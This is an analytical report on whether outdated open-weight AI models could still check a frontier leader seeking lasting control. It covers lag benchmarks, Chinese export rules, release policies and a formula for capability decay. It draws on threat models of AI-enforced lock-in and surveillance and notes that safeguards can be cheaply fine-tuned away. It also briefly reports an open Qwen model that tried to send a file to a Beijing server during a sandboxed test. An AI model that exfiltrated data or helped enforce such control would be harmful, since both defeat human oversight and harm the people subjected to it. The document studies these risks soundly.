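# Whether Outdated Open-Weight AI Models Can Still Constrain a Frontier Leader

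## What a stale open-weight model is, and what it would have to counterbalance

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the strongest ones come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best systems on their own servers. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. The leader is the company, state or coalition that controls the most capable AI.

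Public copies of a model come up in debates about AI and the concentration of power because they stay in many hands whatever the leader does afterwards. But a copy downloaded today will do roughly the same things in five years, and by then the leader's systems will have improved. An old copy might therefore fail to limit what a leader can do, even if open models in general can.

### Weights, copies and accounts

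A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a relatively short program that combines them with the user's input. During training, the developer adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's outputs, which takes enormous computing resources. After training, the weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

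Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba published in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers the files on Hugging Face, a public repository, with a few lines of code that load them on the user's own machine. Running a model of that size is harder than storing it. Laptops due in autumn 2026 with a new Nvidia chip can run models of roughly 120 billion weights, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The full Qwen model is twenty times larger and needs servers. An old model's residual capability is what it can still do for its holders with the hardware and tools they actually have. For many holders, that will be well below what the same files could deliver in a data centre.

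*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. Existing copies will still run if the developer deletes the download page or goes out of business. Changing the licence does little, because licence terms are hard to enforce. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. The developer also cannot alter copies remotely, but anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and remove its built-in safeguards that way at little cost.

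A closed model, by contrast, runs only on the provider's servers, and customers use an account to send it data and get answers back. The provider can update the model overnight, restrict what it will answer, or decide who gets an account. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a cloud company are in much the same position as users of a closed one until they download the files.

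Publishing a model's weights is irrevocable only for the developer. A government that can search buildings and seize servers could still destroy copies or control the chips that run them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at publication but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### Near the frontier, lagging, stale

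The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. The lag behaves differently in each of three situations.

Open models are sometimes close to the frontier. According to the Atlantic Council, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models in mid-July 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights later that month. When rivals can download a model nearly as good as the leader's, the leader has little advantage to exploit.

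More often, open models lag behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a September estimate of three to six months for the lag and suggests that it may grow to nine. Each copy becomes outdated, but developers keep releasing newer models, so the public as a whole follows the frontier at a distance.

A stale model is an open-weight model that has fallen behind the frontier and that no newer open release has replaced. If open releases trail the frontier by a steady six months and then stop, the best open model will be eighteen months behind after one year and thirty months behind after two. Unless releases resume, open models will never gain the capabilities that the frontier reaches after the cut-off.

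Alibaba's flagship line went from open to closed weights in about three months. On 12 August 2026 the company released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first time it had done so for a model in its top "Max" class (凤凰网科技, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*, 2026). Alibaba's hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, uses the same weights but adds features for commercial use. On 16 November Alibaba launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights closed. On the company's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the older model to $1.67 with the new one (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Anyone who had downloaded the August model still had it in November, but could no longer expect Alibaba to release the weights of its next flagship.

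Strictly speaking, the August model is not yet stale, because other open releases are still replacing it. *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (The Straits Times) notes that Alibaba promised smaller versions of the new series, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month. Anyone holding the Qwen files can switch to another open model. The August model would become fully stale only if Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the rest did what Alibaba did with its flagship and nobody took their place.

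That could happen by government order. China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. But it may not happen for a long time. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that China would stop releasing open models, and Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases kept coming. American releases would currently be a poor substitute. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes them as voluntary one-offs and says the leading laboratories do not open even their older models.

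### What lasting control requires

A consolidator is a leader that tries to turn its advantage into lasting control over others. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest account of what such control would take. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to try.

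They argue from the reasons governments have fallen in the past. Foreign powers invaded, leaders died and their successors wanted something else, new technology favoured new values, or there was a rebellion. In a rebellion, either soldiers and officials turn on the regime or stand aside while others do, or the population is strong enough to defeat even a loyal army. An institution whose soldiers, police, administrators and workers are AI systems faithful to its goals cannot face a mutiny. A general strike also loses its force, because the population can no longer do harm by withholding work. That leaves open revolt, which is hopeless if the gap in power is large enough.

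A consolidator must therefore prevent rivals from overturning it and the people under it from resisting or leaving. *AGI and Lock-in* says such an institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a competing institution of similar economic or military strength, or escaping its reach, which in the long run would mean settling in space. It argues that surveillance could achieve all this at a bearable cost. In 2022, eight graphics processors with combined computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's rented for about ten dollars an hour. At that price, an AI watcher for every person looked expensive but possible, and the paper predicts that the price will fall.

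The paper warns that a faithful AI may fail to understand what a much more capable unfaithful one is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge, perhaps by banning anything better. With a stale model, that condition is already met, because the old copy is weaker than the system watching it. The paper's main uncertainty about how much control is necessary is cybersecurity, since a very centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive. If old copies can threaten an established regime at all, it is probably through such attacks.

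The argument also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A consolidator still working toward that position has much less. It depends on human staff and paying customers, and other states still have armies. An old model that could do nothing against the established regime might still hinder a consolidator at this earlier stage. So anything that makes domination by a consolidator impossible, slower or harder should count as a counterweight.

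### Four ways an old copy might get in the way

**Exit** means being able to run a model of one's own instead of depending on the leader for AI. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, which was possible because OpenAI held the records on its servers. The Atlantic Council cites the case in arguing for open weights, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own premises keeps both the model and the records. But a court order in a copyright suit is a mild form of dependence, and the case doesn't show that anyone needed to escape it. The replacement model may also carry risks of its own. Stan mentions that in October the AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

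**Defence.** A copy might help its holders detect and resist what a consolidator does to them, most obviously by finding vulnerabilities in their own software before an attacker does. In the nearest example so far, a modest one, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it opened the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, according to Ding and Anderson. The developer did that work, using a model that was then new. To defend itself with an old copy, a hospital or ministry would have to do the same work itself, years later, against an opponent with far better tools.

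**Deterrence.** A group that can credibly threaten to harm a consolidator may deter it. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in fourteen countries. This is evidence that people with an open model can do damage across borders, but deterrence requires more than that. The threatened party also has to know who might attack and believe that it will be spared if it shows restraint, and anonymous criminals give it no way to know either. The consolidator and its supporters can also use the same models against everyone else.

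An old model can serve as the base for a stronger one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives two examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received funding from the Japanese government's AI programme, and its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects avoided the cost of starting from scratch. But DeepSeek and Alibaba were still publishing models at the time, so neither case shows how far a group could get with a base that is no longer updated.

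### Relative and absolute capability

Relative capability is how strong a model is compared with the rival's model. Absolute capability is whether it can do a given task, whatever the rival has. When the frontier advances, a stale model loses relative capability but keeps its absolute capability. If it could translate a legal contract when it was released, it can still do so after the leader has built a far better model.

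Whether a user can leave the leader depends mostly on the absolute capability of the model it would use instead. A clinic that wants its notes typed up without sending them to the leader only needs a model that can do that task. But a model that is good enough to get by with may not be good enough to compete with. A law firm with an old model may be unable to afford to leave if it would lose clients to firms that use the leader's newest one.

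Defence seems to depend more on how the defender's model compares with the attacker's, since the attacker's model may find flaws that the defender's misses. How much this matters depends on the number of flaws. If a piece of software has only a few serious flaws and an old model can find them all, a stronger model gives the attacker no advantage. If the number of flaws is practically endless, an attacker with a stronger model will always be able to find one that the defender missed.

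Deterrence requires an attack that succeeds, but the leader keeps changing the target by repairing its systems with newer models. Some harms, however, may depend on a fixed level of skill. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects the cyber and later the biological abilities of models to "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", as Ding and Anderson quote him. A threshold here is the level of absolute capability at which a model begins to constrain a consolidator in some respect. Whether such thresholds exist, and whether any published model has passed one, may depend on the harm.

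For deterrence, a newer open model may also fail to replace an older one. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open release. A newer open model can therefore be better at nearly everything but worse at cyberattacks. The older copy might remain the best one available to someone who wants to inflict damage, and the stock of open models could go stale in offensive cyber ability while new releases keep it current in every other respect.

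The prospects for rebuilding from an open-weight model are mixed. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's own trials, Qwen3.8-Max started from a research paper on training methods, with no code. In about five days it reproduced all six of the paper's main results, tried eighteen ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics benchmark. Outsiders need not accept a vendor's showcase, but if the result holds, anyone with the files can use that research ability permanently. The work took 33 training jobs on graphics processors, though, and a consolidator can withhold hardware. Improving on one's own starting point also doesn't mean catching a leader that is improving too, with better models and more chips.

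Suppose that new open-weight releases have stopped while the leader's systems keep improving. Would the copies people already have, run on the hardware they can still get, prevent a consolidator from gaining lasting control, or make that slower or harder? If so, would they work through exit, defence, deterrence or rebuilding, and for how long after the last release? Must they first have passed some threshold of absolute capability?

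## Benchmark and release records: how large the gap is and whether new models will come

Developers have never stopped releasing open models, so every measurement of the gap comes from a period when new ones were still coming out. Most measurements put the best open model three to ten months behind the best closed one. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the gap, and some from what closed developers keep private. Whether new open models will keep coming became much less certain in the second half of 2026.

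### Months and points

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being informative once the good models all score close to full marks, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the May 2026 edition of the ECI, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) 158.

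The gap between the best open score and the best score overall can be measured in points on a given day or in months of lag. The lag is easy to grasp, but it depends on how fast the frontier was moving, so the same eight-point gap can mean a longer lag in a slow year than in a fast one.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of seven points. It measured the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given level and an open model matching it. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after its release, whereas in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

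Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months and eight points over the first five months of 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had also changed its method. For each day in the period, the new method took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model.

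A four-month gap and an eight-point gap seem inconsistent at first. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose a little over nine points in eight and a half months, or about 13 points a year. At 13 or 14 points a year, the top score would take about seven months to rise eight points.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the word "significantly". Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, more than GPT-5 but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind on 28 May, the last day Epoch examined. But each score has a margin of error, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If the open model scores higher than a closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples,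 Epoch counts it as having caught up. An open model that is probably somewhat worse than a closed one can pass this test, and the lag is then measured from a later date. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The last month or so comes from the frontier rising in steps. A smooth line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro would have passed Kimi K2.6's score in September 2025, but the lag is measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November.

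So the best open model might plausibly equal a frontier at most as recent as that of four months ago. Six or seven months is a better figure for judging whether a public copy could stand in for the leader's model, because the 5 per cent rule resolves uncertainty in the open model's favour.

### Other indices and narrower tests

By late November 2026, the gap looked wide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, Tom's Hardware reports. These points are not ECI points. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 47 under the current rules. Artificial Analysis had changed those rules in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. American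 developers had also released much better models. The open models' fall since July, when Kimi K3 ranked fourth, is therefore partly real and partly due to the new rules, and the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

Narrower tests tend to give longer lags than Epoch AI's general index. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page includes a September 2026 test of visual reasoning using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware appears to cite the same finding as a gap in "intelligence", but it concerns cyber skills, according to Epoch's own summary.

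People who run models on a single consumer graphics card are probably more than four months behind the frontier, because the four-month figure comes from much larger models. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for such a card were a year or less behind.

### What distorts the figures

A model's score on a well-known test will overstate what it can do elsewhere if its developers trained it on similar exercises or failed to remove the test questions from its training data. Private benchmarks, whose questions the organisers keep secret, are harder to prepare for.

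An informal 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks suggests that open models trail closed ones by much longer on private benchmarks. The latest gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. It measured the gap as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

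The exact numbers are uncertain. They rest on only about 110 usable crossings over more than three years, and deciding which to count took judgement because few benchmarks test every important model. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI, for instance, had access to part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores and so exaggerated the gap. But the direction is believable. Epoch names the same weakness in its May estimate and thinks open developers probably tune their models more aggressively to public tests. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports numerous complaints that Alibaba had done this with Qwen 3.5. Lambert builds open models and is one of their keenest advocates, so he has no obvious motive to disparage them.

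Hosting, by contrast, may make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often rent Chinese models from outside hosts that promise not to store data. Some hosts run the models with subtle faults that lower the scores. Similar faults could also weaken a stale model in actual use, because its holders will eventually have to run it themselves, and a ministry or a small firm can get the set-up slightly wrong just as professional hosts can.

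Missing scores can also affect the measured gap. In October 2025, Epoch had too few results to rate some of the newest open models and warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was. Its May 2026 table also has no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released a month earlier.

The largest omission is unreleased closed models. Epoch can only rate models that outsiders can test, and leading companies do not always release their best ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of the delay between the end of training and release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as the paper assumes, 114 days passed before the company released Fable. Open developers also take time to publish, but their delay does not narrow the gap for the public, because a leader can use its own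 model as soon as training ends, while everyone else has to wait for the open model's release. If a delay of nearly four months is typical, Epoch's stricter six-month lag becomes about ten months behind what the leader has in-house, which is the more relevant figure for a contest with a consolidator.

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. By their reckoning, that time has halved with each era. In the early era, Llama 2 initially scored 40 points on their combined measure to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 76, and open models did not catch up until July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and a DeepSeek model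 matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 opened the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

This trend rests on three points, and the choice of starting model affects it. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. A more basic difficulty is that the first model of an era does not stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The earlier gap of eight and a half months therefore covered about two releases, while the 4.8 months that Kimi K2.6 needed covered nearly three. Open models now reach a given level sooner, but the frontier has also moved further by then.

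Cloutier and colleagues do not fully trust their scores either. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined test, yet they still use Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on real tasks.

In February 2026, Lambert thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. He was surprised that it was so small, given how much more computing power, data and money the American companies have. One likely reason is distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which a later section discusses. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. On balance, the record supports a lag of between six and ten months, with no clear trend towards zero. The American releases of autumn 2026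 may have lengthened it.

### The Chinese export rules

A decision by the Chinese government could affect nearly all of the strongest open models at once, and the government had been considering restrictions for months. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting, President Xi Jinping publicly urged China to encourage open source.

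On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export-control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans include models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Ordinary flagship models fall under the restrictions, so exporting them would require a licence.

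ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the closest reading of the restriction on large models. It covers weights as well as private material such as source code, and it applies to any model that meets one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
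- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and the Qwen model whose weights Alibaba published in August.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency, worldwide use or some similar measure. The draft does not say whose rankings count.

The size limit would soon cover many more models. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass two trillion. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A developer could keep its open models just under the limit, but that would hold them back while frontier models grew.

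The Straits Times describes a narrower rule than ChinaTalk does. It says the restriction applies to models that are very large or highly ranked and were also trained on "important data", a broad Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability. If so, a company might avoid the licence requirement by choosing its training data carefully, whereas under ChinaTalk's account a model's size alone would trigger it.

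Neither reading amounts to a ban on open weights. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. The ministry also promises automatic licences for exports connected with open-source development, which companies would receive by registering. The rules would therefore not affect copies already released, and the public-domain exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules take effect.

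But the draft does give the ministry advance notice of releases and a chance to refuse them. Companies had to start registering covered exports before the catalogue was final. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with such an interim requirement. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing showing that it could cut off open models, without intending to do so now.

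The rules would also make hosted access more attractive relative to publishing weights. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. A company unsure whether it may publish its weights could sell access to the model instead. The public consultation ran until 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

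Webster gives reasons to expect Beijing to keep allowing open models. They have shown that China is not far behind, they undercut expensive American rivals, and they may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve every user while training the next model, and a published model can run on other people's hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and running a top model requires costly equipment. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds, and if he is right, the releases most at risk are those most useful for deterrence.

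### Companies with reasons to hold back

A developer may keep a model's weights closed even when the government permits their release, as Alibaba did with its November flagship. A DeepSeek policy dated 3 December 2026 sets out when the company might do the same. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will sort each new model into one of three levels based on its abilities in each area.

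DeepSeek will run only the standard checks on a model that is weaker than the best open models in an area. If the model equals or beats the best open models but still trails the closed frontier, DeepSeek will assess the risks further and ask its internal ethics committee for approval. It may publish such a model in stages. If a model matches or beats the leading closed systems in even one area, the company must show an adequate margin of safety before it releases the weights. If it can't, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit certain abilities.

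DeepSeek also plans to test models with its online service's protections switched off, since the downloadable files do not include them. Permission to offer a model online does not imply permission to publish it, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. DeepSeek has not closed any particular model.

These levels are relative. The strictest one depends on what closed companies can do at the time, so DeepSeek can publish more capable models as the frontier advances, as long as they stay behind it. If applied consistently, the policy would preserve a lag and make it harder for open models to catch up, but it would not freeze them at a fixed level. The size limit in the Chinese draft, by contrast, stays at two trillion parameters however large frontier models become.

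It is hard to guess how strictly DeepSeek will apply its policy. An October 2026 analysis cited by Actualno found that only 3.6 per cent of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies in recent years came with published safety results. A company that seriously documented a safety margin for each strong release would be unusual in its industry, and might well release its models later as a result.

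Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, Tom's Hardware reports. The region now has spare computing capacity, but Chinese developers that want it have to wait. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but the forthcoming Huawei Ascend 950DT is rated at two quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

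A chip shortage lengthens the lag, but it leaves models outdated only if developers give up altogether, which Z.ai has not done. Refusing a licence would block one release, and refusing licences generally could stop flagship releases from every Chinese company the rule covers.

### Who could take over

Meta, once a large supplier of open models, has already become less important. Lambert writes that the open models people talked about used to be almost always Meta's Llamas, but that in the year to February 2026 they all came from China. When Meta released Muse Spark that April, it was available only through the company's own service. The lag did not jump when China took the lead in open models from the United States, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others were already publishing strong models.

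That is encouraging for anyone who relies on open weights, but it shows only that several independent developers could replace one that stopped releasing models. Although the Chinese companies compete with each other, they answer to the same government and depend on the same scarce chips, so a government decision or chip shortage that stopped one could stop the rest.

Western open models are competitive at small sizes. In November the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8-27B. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Google had not followed up its open Gemma 4 models of April. On Epoch's May table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, stood nearly 11 ECI points below Kimi K2.6. If Chinese developers stopped releasing flagship models, people could keep using the existing ones,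 but judging by scores so far, the newest Western models would at first be weaker than the old Chinese ones.

American policy leaves room for more open-weight releases. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly does not cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). That removes one possible obstacle but gives companies no reason to publish their weights. Washington can also restrict access to closed models. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restrictions (KSAT, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). Other governments may want weights of their own as a result, but they would still need a developer who can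 train a frontier model and is willing to give it away.

### From a lagging model to a frozen one

Lag estimates track successive open models, so they apply only to users who switch to each new one. In May 2026 such a user was four to six months behind the released frontier. Lambert notes that many users set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. These users already rely on a frozen model, even if Moonshot or DeepSeek keeps publishing new ones.

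Epoch's October method would not detect a halt in open-model releases. It averages the lag only over levels that open models have reached, so if releases ended tomorrow, the average would stay at about three months however far the frontier moved. The day-by-day method used in May would show a steadily growing lag.

The scores of individual old models are more informative. Llama 3.1-405B was level with the frontier when it came out in July 2024. Fifteen months later, in Epoch's October 2025 table, it had 128 points, 22 fewer than GPT-5's 150.

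## Theory: how quickly a frozen model loses relative strength

How fast a frozen model falls behind depends mainly on how fast the frontier moves. The decline is easiest to calculate with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Frontier horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the doubling time describes their pace.

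### A formula for the decline

Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every T months, and an open model comes out with a lag of L months. On release day its horizon equals the one the frontier had L months earlier. Nobody then improves or replaces it. After t more months, the frontier has gone through (L + t)/T doublings since it stood at the open model's level. The old model's horizon, as a fraction of the frontier's, is therefore:

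2^(−(L + t)/T)

If an open model lags the frontier by four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, the open model starts with half the frontier's horizon. If the open model stays unchanged, it has 1/16 of the frontier's horizon after one year and 1/128 after two. For example, if the frontier starts at 16 hours and the open model at 8, then two years later the frontier is at 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, while the open model is still at 8.

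The same four-month lag gives very different results at other doubling times:

| Doubling time (T) | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| 3 months | 2/5 | 1/40 | 1/645 |
| 2 months | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/16,384 |

The starting lag matters less than the doubling time. Raising the lag from four months to ten, to allow for models that the leader has not released, divides every figure in the row for a four-month doubling time by 2.8. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to three divides the two-year figure by 40.

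If open developers lag but keep releasing new models, each release resets t to about zero, and the ratio stays near 2^(−L/T). A constant lag in months gives a constant ratio only while T is constant. If the doubling time falls from four months to two and open developers stay four months behind, their newest models drop from half the frontier's horizon to a quarter. They would have to cut the lag to two months to stay at half.

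### How long a doubling takes

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures horizons by giving models 228 tasks, mostly in software, and comparing their success with how long the tasks take people. In January it estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) since 2019, every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023 and every 89 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024. A four-month doubling time is therefore a moderate assumption, and two months is faster than any of these trends.

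The figures become less reliable as horizons get longer. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

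Changing the tasks can also change the ratio between the same two models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the original GPT-4 on METR's old task set, and it is 61 times on the new one. Measured in doublings, the gap grew proportionally less, from 4.7 to 5.9, so the number of doublings is a steadier measure than the ratio.

The ECI offers a partly independent check. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success corresponded to about five ECI points in the models METR has tested. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's trend since 2023. By the same rule, the eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 leaves the open model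 with about a third of the frontier's horizon.

Llama 3.1-405B is a rough test of the formula. It matched the frontier at release, so with a four-month doubling time, it should have had about 1/13 of the frontier's horizon after fifteen months. Its actual deficit of 22 points corresponds to 4.4 doublings, or about 1/21 of the frontier's horizon. The formula somewhat underestimated the decline, probably because the frontier jumped when OpenAI introduced reasoning models two months after Llama's release.

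### When AI speeds up AI research

The doubling time has already changed at least once. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Human researchers can produce such a speed-up with a better training method.

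Feedback would produce a more lasting acceleration. The leader uses its best model for research, the research produces a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the next round. Someone with an old copy can also use it for research, but its contribution stays the same each year unless that research improves the model.

Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles in the next four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A frozen model that starts with half the frontier's horizon then has 1/21 of it after a year and about 1/830 after two, compared with 1/16 and 1/128 if every doubling took four months. Open developers who keep releasing models four months behind the frontier also lose ground, and after two years their newest model has less than a quarter of the frontier's horizon. Growth would have to slow before month 40, because the shrinking doubling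 times add up to 40 months and the horizon would then be infinite.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether such feedback has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

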